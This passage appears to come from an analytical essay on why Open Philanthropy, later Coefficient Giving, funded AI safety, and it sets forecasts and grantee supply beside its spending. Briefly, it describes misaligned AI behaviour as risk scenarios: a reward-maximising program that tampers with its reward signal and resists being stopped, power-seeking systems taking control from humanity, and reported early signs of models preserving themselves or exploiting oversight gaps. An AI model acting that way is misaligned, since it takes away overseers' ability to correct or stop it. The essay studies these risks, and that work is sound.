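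That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines much more intelligent than people might escape human control. Karnofsky skimmed it before publication and thought it repeated MIRI's arguments more clearly and carefully. He expected machine-learning researchers to ignore or pan it.

Instead, the book attracted much favourable attention, including from public figures. Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that aligning a machine's goals with human values was a real problem. Friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which suggested that the colleagues had not already refuted them. He read the published criticisms and did not find them compelling. Nobody in the field used an argument like his about tools and agents, so it could hardly explain their earlier silence. Karnofsky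 describes this as his most dramatic change of mind about the experts.

Karnofsky's staff paused their investigation when they heard that the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run organisation, was planning a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Lempel attended with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky relied on reports from the conference. Afterwards, many well-known researchers signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter's wording was too broad for Karnofsky to treat it as an endorsement of Bostrom, but together with the reports, it persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments he had imagined in 2012 did not exist.

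The staff's reading of that letter deserves some suspicion. In their 2015 write-up of the cause, Karnofsky's staff reasoned that if the signatories really thought losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If the signatories did not think so, they had still signed without a public disclaimer, which suggested that people well placed to examine the question were not doing so, and the staff considered that a reason for concern too. This reasoning holds only if a different response from the experts, such as refusing to sign or publishing a careful rebuttal, would have lowered the staff's concern. The staff did look for rebuttals, writing to senior computer scientists and reading an online discussion of Bostrom's book. They complained that many critics attacked a weak version of the argument, in which conscious machines turn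 hostile, instead of the version in which a machine faithfully pursues a badly specified goal.

### The ranking of March 2015

By March 2015, geoengineering no longer ranked above AI, but biosecurity still did. Open Philanthropy (2015) made hiring a biosecurity specialist its highest priority and put AI in a second group with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and projects that would reduce several risks at once. (Geomagnetic storms are disturbances caused by the sun that can damage power grids.)

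The reasons for giving AI a lower priority had also changed. The staff now called AI highly important and thought it might be the only risk on their list more threatening than biological ones. But they were unsure where to send the money, because the field was small and Elon Musk had just promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, which might pay for everything worth funding. Biosecurity had more funding opportunities and was complex enough to need a full-time specialist.

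Open Philanthropy's comparison of risks was rough. In the comments on GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015), Karnofsky explained that "somewhat conjunctive" in the public table of priorities meant that the imagined scenario required several specific events to happen together, which made it less likely. He added that for the most uncertain risks, staff judged relative likelihood mostly on this basis.

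The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals then showed them how many people wanted to do the research. The institute offered a first $6 million of Musk's money, and about 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million. Lempel reviewed the first round with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu. They concluded that the institute would have to reject promising projects, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in total.

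Part of the problem was that Musk's gift required the institute to pay out $2 million in each of three years, so it couldn't spend all $6 million if it also supported one- or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's money got around this limit. But the pool of applicants was weaker than its size suggests. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy reported significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's polling of reviewers had implied. Some strong proposals from leading universities dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were small for the effort of applying. Few of the winners worked on deep learning, the method behind most of the field's recent progress.

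Open Philanthropy then hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition, to survey the whole field. It later put him in charge of its AI grants. Musk's money did not close the gap, though Karnofsky had feared it might.

### The 2016 case

During 2015 Karnofsky also came to think that AI might transform the world much sooner than he had supposed. In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why he put the chance of this happening within 20 years at 10% or more, an estimate on which the case for taking up AI depended. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would give a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. To make the forecast less vague, he listed developments that would count, such as AI that could do the jobs of most of the world's full-time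 workers at about the same cost as employing them, or AI that could replace human scientists in developing a technology as important as those of the industrial revolution.

He started with surveys. In the one he thought most useful, leading researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines doing most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff and were unusually keen on the technology. He also considered when computers might match the brain's processing power, but thought this had little to do with when AI would match the brain's abilities.

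He gave more weight to long conversations with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, young researchers he knew as friends through GiveWell and effective altruism. With three others, they listed the "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people can do and machines could not yet do. The list was fairly short, and no item clearly needed decades of trial and error. He would have lowered his estimate if the list had been long and varied. Together, the participants' estimates implied 10% or more.

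Karnofsky took recent results in AI to suggest that a few general methods might work across many tasks. In a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained person. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. These results also undermined his argument about tools. With reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, building an agent may be easier than building a tool. Deep learning also produces systems whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

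The 10% estimate mattered because Karnofsky based his case for AI on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. To rank above an otherwise equal cause that was certain to matter, AI needed stakes more than ten times as large. He thought it had them, and called AI "something of an outlier" in importance. He still expected AI to do more good than harm overall, and thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely but still likely enough to matter. Without the 10% estimate, he would probably have kept AI as a focus area but given it a lower priority.

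He also argued that the problem was neglected. Most of the few groups working on AI risk had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience with mainstream machine learning. Leading researchers had little professional incentive to think about the risks.

Tractability was the weakest part of the case for funding AI work. Karnofsky had long believed that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. He now thought this argument was weaker if AI might reach that point within 20 years, and researchers had shown him problems they could already work on. One involved a program that learns by maximising a reward signal. If it became capable enough, it might tamper with the signal and resist anyone who tried to stop it, even if it had behaved well in every test. Even if the research led nowhere, funding it would train people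 who could help later.

He did not expect to spend much money on AI. Few grants were ready to make, and he wasn't sure how long it would take to find as many as in other areas. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (2016), he expected to recommend at least $10 million in each of three other areas: criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. AI would get Dewey full-time, plus a significant part of his own time and that of Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He normally preferred causes that had plenty of grants ready to make and needed little staff time, because Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff than of money. He made an exception for AI and promised a formal review after about a year.

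The early grants were modest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support* (2016) records a $100,000 grant in March. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a $5.5 million grant to help launch Russell's new centre at Berkeley, the funder's largest AI grant up to then. A much larger grant to OpenAI followed in 2017.

The post announcing the priority ends with a list of reservations:

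- His estimate of timelines was highly debatable, and he could not publish all the conversations behind it.
- His closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing one another's views in an "echo chamber".
- Publicity might lead to exaggerated press coverage and then to premature regulation.
- Companies and researchers might do all the useful work without his help.
- Planning for a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile.
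- Catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent, and early work would then look like a waste.

The reservation about an echo chamber matters most for explaining the decision. Dewey had worked for two of the few organisations in the field and held a research post with a third, MIRI. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI when Karnofsky criticised it, had since become a research analyst at GiveWell and wrote the reviews of surveys and past forecasts that Karnofsky used. It made sense to consult them, since hardly anyone else had studied the subject, but they were unlikely to conclude that the subject was unimportant.

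Before the announcement, Karnofsky's staff sought outside views by asking 35 AI researchers they did not know well for a conversation. They particularly hoped to find critics, and 25 researchers agreed to talk. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of those they spoke to seemed broadly supportive. But most had not thought about the question for long, and a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk.

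### How well the three explanations fit

Grantee supply is the weakest of the three explanations. MIRI raised $1.2 million in 2014, and Bostrom's institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. In 2014, Open Philanthropy had described a substantial commitment to a cause as being ready to spend $5 million to $30 million a year. It could have funded both organisations in full with less than half of the lower figure. Karnofsky chose AI knowing that there was little to fund, and used staff time to create more. At most, supply mattered because the Future of Life Institute's competition reassured him that researchers would apply if someone offered money.

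Changed evidence is a better explanation, but much of it was evidence about experts' views. Progress in machine learning shortened Karnofsky's timelines and weakened his argument about tool AI, but the evidence about experts changed more. How far that should have moved him depends on whether experts with strong objections would have voiced them.

An example with invented numbers makes this clearer. Suppose Karnofsky began 70% sure that experts had strong objections. If they had none, suppose there was a 90% chance that he would hear none. If they did have some, suppose there was only a 20% chance that he would still hear none, because a famous book and direct questions tend to draw people out. After hearing none, he should be 34% sure that the objections exist:

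(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.34

Now suppose busy experts seldom argue about such things, so he had a 70% chance of hearing nothing even if they had strong objections. His confidence should then fall only from 70% to 64%.

On the charitable reading, Karnofsky had better evidence in 2015 than in 2012. The experts' silence meant little in 2012, because few of them had considered the question. By 2015 many had, and his staff had looked for objections. His prediction of what he would find was wrong, and he publicly changed his mind.

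A sceptic would say that the lack of a good rebuttal is weak evidence of danger. Researchers who thought the danger absurd had little reason to spend weeks refuting it. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Karnofsky replied that he could find no systematic argument for that view. Ng may have thought it didn't need one. Karnofsky also decided which objections counted, although in 2007 he had felt unqualified to judge the argument itself. The lack of a good rebuttal also doesn't establish that the danger is close, or that anyone can usefully prepare for it. Karnofsky's case for both claims depended heavily on a small circle of advisers.

 

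**Funders' views** explain the part of the decision that the evidence does not. In June 2014 Berger and Karnofsky had the same notes and colleagues but disagreed about how promising AI was. Karnofsky was leaning towards AI before Bostrom's book came out, so the book's reception strengthened a view he was already forming. It also persuaded others, since by March 2015 the published ranking listed AI as possibly the gravest risk.

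His growing trust in effective altruists also played a part, by his own account. By 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had real expertise in the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. The people arguing for the cause were therefore the closest there were to experts on it. He had some grounds for trusting them, because Open Philanthropy had used its own criteria to choose causes between 2013 and 2015 and ended up favouring several that effective altruists already favoured, including biosecurity and farm animal welfare. He also shared a house with Beckstead, who was closer to the community than he was, and considered his changing social circle a real but relatively minor influence.

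Karnofsky did not think he had been stubborn or made simple logical errors before 2012, and he acknowledged that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones. He designed Open Philanthropy to give major weight to the judgement of a few individuals, so his change of mind could become its policy within about a year.

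## Did spending follow forecasts of when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be?

Spending followed forecasts only after 2022, and with a delay of about two years. Before then, Open Philanthropy's AI grants grew several-fold while its published odds of AI arriving barely changed. Forecast timelines shortened sharply in 2022, and by 2024 AI received most of the funding. Timelines have since shortened again and AI spending has multiplied, but biosecurity spending has grown about as fast. Forecasts therefore explain why the budget grew recently better than they explain how it was divided among causes.

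### Cotra's estimate from computing power

Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast came from one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, whom it had asked for one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020) uses a four-step method to estimate when somebody could afford the computing power to train transformative AI.

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
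2. Lower that number each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods.
3. Estimate how many operations the best-funded project could buy each year, as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.
4. Find the year in which the affordable number overtakes the required one.

Nobody knew the number in the first step, so Cotra drew six estimates from biology and gave each a weight. One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another was all the computation performed by animal brains over evolutionary history. Three assumed a model that does about as much computing as a brain, and differed in how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well (its "horizon"). The sixth assumed a model with about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

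The last column of the table is an illustration based on two invented numbers. It assumes that the largest affordable training run was 10^24 operations in 2020 and grows tenfold every three and a half years. The other columns are Cotra's.

| Anchor | Operations needed in 2020 | Lowest the need falls | Weight | Year affordable, in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 10^26 | 5% | 2031 |
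| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 | 20% | 2039 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 | 10% | 2045 |
| Medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 | 30% | 2046 |
| Long horizon (weeks to decades) | 10^38 | 10^34 | 15% | 2055 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^36 | 10% | 2062 |

Adding the weights from the top gives a 35% chance by 2045 and 65% by 2046, so the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2046. The weights sum to 90% because Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. Her actual model gave each anchor a wide range of values instead of a single number. It produced a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036.

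The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, replaced the parameters he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Karnofsky still called the method the best available way to reach a best guess in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, published on his blog, Cold Takes. But in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard and defended the model as a way to set limits on the date.

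Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The odds for 2036 roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65. She gave three main reasons: AI had progressed faster than she expected, training on short tasks looked more likely to be enough, and she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. Because the last reason is a change of definition, some of the ten-year shift is unrelated to the pace of AI progress.

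### Carlsmith's estimate of the danger

A date alone gives a funder no reason to worry. Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the danger in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He split the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- People can build AI systems that plan, and that understand the world well enough to gain power in it: 65%.
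- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- Building such systems safely is much harder than building ones that seek power but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some of the systems in use do seek power and cause great damage: 65%.
- The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control: 40%.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

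Shorter timelines alone could not have produced that revision. Only the first step in Carlsmith's estimate concerns when AI arrives, and even if that step were certain, the product of all the steps would be just 8%. Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about what such systems would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejects the whole calculation. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he accused Carlsmith of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", meaning that a writer can make any event look unlikely by cutting it into enough steps and giving each a middling probability. If all six of Carlsmith's probabilities rise by ten percentage points (with the last capped at 99%), the answer goes from 5% to between 12% and 13%. That is a reason to distrust the precise figure, though splitting a claim into steps also lets critics see which step they dispute.

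### Forecasters outside the funder

Cotra and Carlsmith both worked for the organisation whose spending their forecasts might justify, so outside forecasts are a useful check. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by about 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. On Metaculus, the median date for a first general AI system fell from the 2050s to about 2040 during 2022, and to the early 2030s in 2023.

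Outsiders' forecasts shifted in the same direction as Cotra's, and the researchers' shifted later than hers. This is evidence against the suspicion that her 2022 update only reflected her environment at Open Philanthropy. But the researchers' dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, those asked when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

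In all three surveys, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Between 2016 and 2023, a funder who relied on the surveys alone would have come to expect AI sooner, but would have had no reason to think it more dangerous.

Forecasts have moved less steadily since then. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July. In its second-quarter update for 2026, the group said its timelines were only slightly shorter than before.

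### AI compared with pandemics

AI's share of funding depends on how AI compares with other causes, so a rise in the estimated danger of AI matters only if estimates for the other causes rise less. The main alternative was biosecurity. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics.

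The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular risks, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events over short periods. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams, with prizes for persuading others. After months of this, the two groups still disagreed widely about AI.

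The last column of the table shows what share of a budget for the two causes AI would get if each cause's funding were proportional to its risk. Logarithmic returns imply this split when the causes are otherwise alike.

| Forecaster | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemics | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 3.3% | 75% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 75% |
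| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 97% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 3% | 80% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 0.8% | 73% |

The superforecasters thought AI about eight times less likely than the experts did to cause extinction, and people often cite them as a reason to spend less on it. They do give a reason to spend less on catastrophic risks as a whole. But they were even more dismissive of engineered pathogens, so their numbers favour AI within a longtermist budget at least as strongly as the experts' do. (The ratio of 38 to 1 rests on a median of one in ten thousand, which is too small to take literally.)

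These estimates imply that AI should have received around three quarters of the combined AI and biosecurity money by 2020. It received about half in 2017 to 2019, and between half and two thirds of Open Philanthropy's spending on the two causes in early 2022. Either the funder thought biosecurity grants did more good per unit of risk, or it could not find enough AI grants, or its staff did not share Ord's view of the ratio between the two risks. Whichever explanation is right, the argument for giving AI a large share was published well before funders did so.

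### The forecasts beside the money

The funding figures below are the ones given earlier for Open Philanthropy and its successor. Figures before 2021 come from the fitted trend line, and those from 2024 cover a broader set of grants.

| Year | Forecasts | AI grants | AI's share of AI and biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky: at least 10% by 2036 | about $12M | – |
| 2017 | Oxford researchers, in private: median 2034 | about $22M | 49% (all funders, 2017–2019) |
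| 2020 | Cotra: 15% by 2036, median 2050 | about $50M | – |
| 2021 | Karnofsky: over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060. Carlsmith: 5% risk | $64M | – |
| 2022 | Cotra: 35% by 2036, median 2040. Carlsmith: over 10% risk | – | 51–66% (early in the year) |
| 2023 | AI researchers: median 2047 | – | – |
| 2024 | Berger: AI matters more than he had thought | $168M | 85% |
| 2025 | Berger: timelines have "seemingly shortened" | $351M | 84% |
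| 2026 | Coefficient Giving: perhaps within a few years | over $1,000M | roughly 82–87% |

From 2016 to 2021, AI grants grew about fivefold, but Karnofsky's published forecast barely changed. In 2016 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, or by 2036. In 2021, in Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, he put the chance by 2036 at more than 10% and named Cotra's framework as the main factor behind his forecast. Keeping the chance at 10% with five fewer years left implies a slightly higher chance in each remaining year, about 0.7% instead of 0.5%, but that increase is far too small to explain a fivefold rise in spending. The growth looks like a funder acting slowly on a belief it already held.

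Private forecasts may have put AI sooner than published ones did. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Ord reported forecasts he collected in 2017 from well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what people can, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill added that close advisers to Open Philanthropy then had timelines of 10 to 20 years, and that people around the funder generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's 2020 median. These are recollections from people with some stake in the answer, although Ord was reading from saved forecasts. If they are right, Cotra's report put AI later than its own community expected, and the short timelines already existed in 2017. Those timelines would explain why the funder was in the field at all, but not why it spent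 so much more in 2021 than in 2017.

**Between 2022 and 2024**, forecasts fit spending much better. If AI's weight in the logarithmic model is proportional to the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036, Cotra's update from 15% to 35% multiplies that weight by 2.3. AI's share should then rise from 51–66% in early 2022 to 71–82%. It was 85% in 2024, though a broader definition of AI grants accounts for part of the difference. The assumption of proportionality is crude, but the calculation shows that forecasts changed enough to produce most of the rise in AI's share.

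The delay in spending is harder to explain if funding followed forecasts. Berger wrote in March 2024 that grantmaking on catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet" and that the expansion of 2023 had gone into staff. Technical safety grants fell. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 22tom (2024) counted $28 million in Open Philanthropy's database for 2024 up to October and found that funding, excluding tests of what models can do, had dropped about 80% since 2022. The database was incomplete, and Open Philanthropy's own total for the whole year was $46 million. Even so, the fall came in the two years when ChatGPT appeared and nearly everyone's timelines shortened.

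Berger later called the rate of spending too slow. He blamed trouble making senior hires and disappointment with earlier technical grants, and he thought his organisation had not updated fast enough on how AI progress was changing the value of this research. Its staff had forecast rapid progress better than most, but they were slow to see that better models would also make safety research more productive, because researchers could now use real systems to test predictions they could previously discuss only in theory.

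A review that began at the end of 2022 led to a plan to roughly double catastrophic-risk spending over a few years, if good enough grants turned up. Berger gave three causes: the fall in the funder's assets, the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, and the surge of interest in AI. The first two applied to all catastrophic risks, so only the third could favour AI over biosecurity. Berger had come to expect more transformative outcomes from AI, so he thought it more important to avoid bad ones, whereas some colleagues had expected such breakthroughs all along. He also thought that new laws and government institutes had made the problem more tractable. Philanthropic money remained scarce even as press attention grew.

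Since 2024, spending on AI has risen along with expectations of rapid progress. In Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026, Berger wrote that he had started each of the last few years half-expecting progress to slow, but it had not, and he had come to see continued fast progress as the default. He added in a footnote that extrapolating from recent gains in this way also inflates bubbles. The funder's official language has changed a great deal too. Karnofsky once defended a 10% chance of transformative AI within two decades. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* now refers to a "strong possibility" that AI will soon outperform people in nearly all cognitive domains.

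Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, almost certainly wrote the September 2026 post on scaling up, though some copies have no byline. She leads its work on AI and biosecurity, according to Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen*, and took over AI grants in March 2025. She attributes her shorter timelines to rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies, and her own daily use of the tools. These are reasons to expect AI sooner, but they are not direct evidence that it will do harm. Berger offered more tentative evidence of danger in March 2025, when he described early signs of models trying to preserve themselves or exploiting gaps in human oversight as "suggestive (but not conclusive)".

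Shorter timelines can raise annual spending even if the funder's opinion of the cause stays the same. Suppose a donor has set aside $2 billion to prepare for transformative AI and wants to spend all of it before the technology arrives. That is $67 million a year over 30 years, $133 million over 15, and $400 million over five. Biosecurity has no such deadline, so AI's share of each year's grants should climb as the date approaches.

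AI's share of longtermist funding did not rise, because biosecurity grants grew about as fast. One explanation is that AI progress also made biosecurity work more valuable. Berger noted in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic believed their models were close to being able to help someone design a biological weapon, so people who expect faster AI progress also have some reason to expect worse pandemics. The other explanation is that there was more money. Coefficient Giving was also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals, and Oehlsen's second reason for moving quickly was that she expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations to be ready for them. She thought most of the AI work was worth funding even if AI took much longer to arrive.

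Forecasts did change what kind of AI work funders supported. In 2025 Claire Zabel, a long-serving grantmaker, started a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the other AI teams continued to plan for a range of possible dates.

### Whose forecasts counted

Cotra, Carlsmith and Karnofsky all worked for Open Philanthropy, and so did Tom Davidson, who modelled how quickly AI might go from useful to overwhelming. Cotra also ran the technical safety grants until 2024, when she turned to tracking AI progress and planning for short timelines. When she released her 2020 draft, she warned that its conclusions did not reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Even with that disclaimer, a forecast by the largest donor's staff is bound to influence people who want its money.

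Yudkowsky believes these forecasts influenced the grants too. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the outlook that would decide MIRI's chances of funding. He thinks it was badly wrong to put AI's median arrival 30 years away and its risk under 10%, and that these estimates determined funding while people who expected AI sooner, and thought it deadlier, were only allowed to talk. He asked former insiders to prove him wrong.

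Several commenters tried to rebut *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* in the copy posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One wrote that many Open Philanthropy staff thought risk was above 10% and AI was less than 30 years away. He believed most of the AI safety money went to projects aimed at such scenarios, because staff thought grants could do the most if timelines were short and risk was high. Another considered Carlsmith's low estimate silly at the time and thought most of the grantmakers working on AI risk had higher ones.

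Yudkowsky's experience of a cautious institution and the insiders' memory of urgent colleagues could both be accurate. A funder can choose each project to prepare for dangerous AI in 2035 and still base its total budget on the average of its staff's beliefs, in which that date is one possibility among many. No published record shows how the budget was set, so the thread is not enough to tell whether this happened.

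If longer timelines held spending down, as Yudkowsky argues, that is a good reason to think forecasts mattered. But if the insiders are right, private conviction mattered more than the published reports, which brings the explanation closer to funders' views. Owen Cotton-Barratt judged the reports more kindly than Yudkowsky did, seeing them as earnest attempts to put the reasoning in public where others could criticize it. Yudkowsky replied that the beliefs were still self-serving, because it is hard to hold a view on timelines that is not shaped by what one's funders and friends find comfortable.

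Outsiders had chances to object. David Roodman, an economist, reviewed Cotra's draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued that the method gave dates that were much too late, though he expected his criticism to have no effect. Cotra moved to earlier dates within a year, but the reasons she gave were different from his.

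In 2023 Open Philanthropy went further and paid for disagreement. Its AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 for essays that might change its mind about when AGI would come or how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The winners argued that AI was further off, or safer, than the funder supposed. One of them observed that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years. (People who foresee either enormous growth or extinction have little reason to save, so rates should rise.)

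Yudkowsky thought the results were predictable because an institution that wants to look open-minded rewards critics who think it is too radical and ignores those who think it is too timid. That fairly describes who won, but judges can reward an argument without agreeing with it, and these judges could only choose from the essays people sent in. Later spending is better evidence of the funder's views. Within three years of the contest, Coefficient Giving was committing over $1 billion a year to AI, the opposite of what the winning essays would recommend. If the funder was heeding anyone, it was the people with short timelines, and mostly after events had supported their case.

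### Why being right later is weak evidence about the decision

Berger told Smith in September 2026 that the early AI bets "look quite prescient", and he has good grounds for saying so about the speed of AI. In her 2020 model, Cotra assumed that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had two more years of information, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Berger also notes that specialists have recently predicted the pace of AI better than superforecasters have. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing the present boom, although he thinks her headline date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

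Even the date when transformative AI will arrive is open to dispute. Cotra originally defined transformative AI as software that speeds up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the thread with Yudkowsky, still gives a median date of around 2045 for that. Neither transformative AI by that definition nor an AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can yet judge how accurate the forecasts that mattered most for funding were.

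If AI does arrive early, someone who gave that a 10% chance deserves ten times as much credit as someone who gave it 1%, and a fifth as much as someone who gave it 50%. Open Philanthropy gave it 10%. Berger summed up the original case as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Whether that bet was sound depends on the reasons available in 2016, so it would have been just as sound if AI had stalled.

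A bet's success also doesn't show how the donor decided to make it. A donor who studied the evidence carefully and one who picked up an enthusiasm from friends would both have funded AI safety in 2016, and both would look prescient today. A forecast published in advance, along with the spending it implied, could distinguish them, because others could check whether spending changed when the forecast did. Open Philanthropy published forecasts but no rule for setting budgets from them, and when in 2022 Cotra moved her median date for AI's arrival ten years earlier, its grants for technical safety research fell.

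## Did spending follow the number of organisations able to use it?

Spending only partly followed the number of organisations able to use it. A shortage of people and workable ideas held AI spending back in the early years. But between 2022 and 2024, new AI safety groups appeared quickly while Open Philanthropy's grants for technical research fell. In 2025 those grants more than tripled, faster than organisations normally grow. By then the tightest limit was the funder's own staff, though a funder can choose how much staff time it puts into each dollar.

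A shortage of "supply" can mean that a field lacks researchers, ideas for them to study, or organisations ready to grow. A shortage of staff at the funder is a separate problem, but it looks the same in the yearly spending totals.

### People and ideas in the early years

In Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026, Berger recalls that people and strategy were in short supply early on, so Open Philanthropy paid mainly for training and young research centres and let grantees try different approaches. It had treated its 2015 contribution to the Future of Life Institute's competition similarly. When it reviewed the projects a year and a half after they started, it described the grant as primarily a way to grow the field, which made its success hard to judge.

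MATS, the programme that grew from a $250,000 grant and five fellows, shows how this worked. Its founders were students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative who thought software engineers needed a summer course to prepare for AI safety careers. The first cohort had no permanent full-time staff. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, that summer's cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and 115 people had applied to be mentors. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

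Berger puts the admission rate at 4% to 7%, or about 1,400 to 2,500 applicants for 100 places. By the mid-2020s, then, plenty of people wanted to join the field. It is much harder to tell how many of those rejected could have done good work.

Funding was already a problem for some of the people admitted to MATS. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, scholars reported fewer obstacles to a career in the field at the end of the programme than at the start. Finding mentors and collaborators and writing grant proposals had become easier, but they rated funding a bigger obstacle than before. They may just have started to think about their next salary. Still, Open Philanthropy's technical grants were low in this period, so it was helping to train researchers while paying for less research.

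MATS says it has supported more than 450 researchers in three and a half years. Of those who finished before 2025, it says 80% work in AI safety or security and 10% helped found an organisation that is still active. One of those organisations is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A MATS advertisement quotes Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". As a recruiter, MATS has an interest in presenting favourable figures. It also rejects more than nine in ten applicants, so the people it accepts might have succeeded anyway.

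### Counts of groups and papers

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety organisations, so the table combines two rough outside counts with the spending figures given earlier. The first is an analyst's September 2025 list of technical AI safety groups, with the year each was founded. The second is a count of AI safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, made by a language model that read the title and abstract of every accepted paper.

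| Year | Technical groups founded by then | Safety papers that year | Largest funder's AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 9 | about $40M (trend line) |
| 2021 | 25 | 31 | $64M |
| 2022 | 39 | 48 | – |
| 2023 | 49 | 101 | – |
| 2024 | 64 | 370 | $168M |
| 2025 | 69 (to September) | 744 | $351M |

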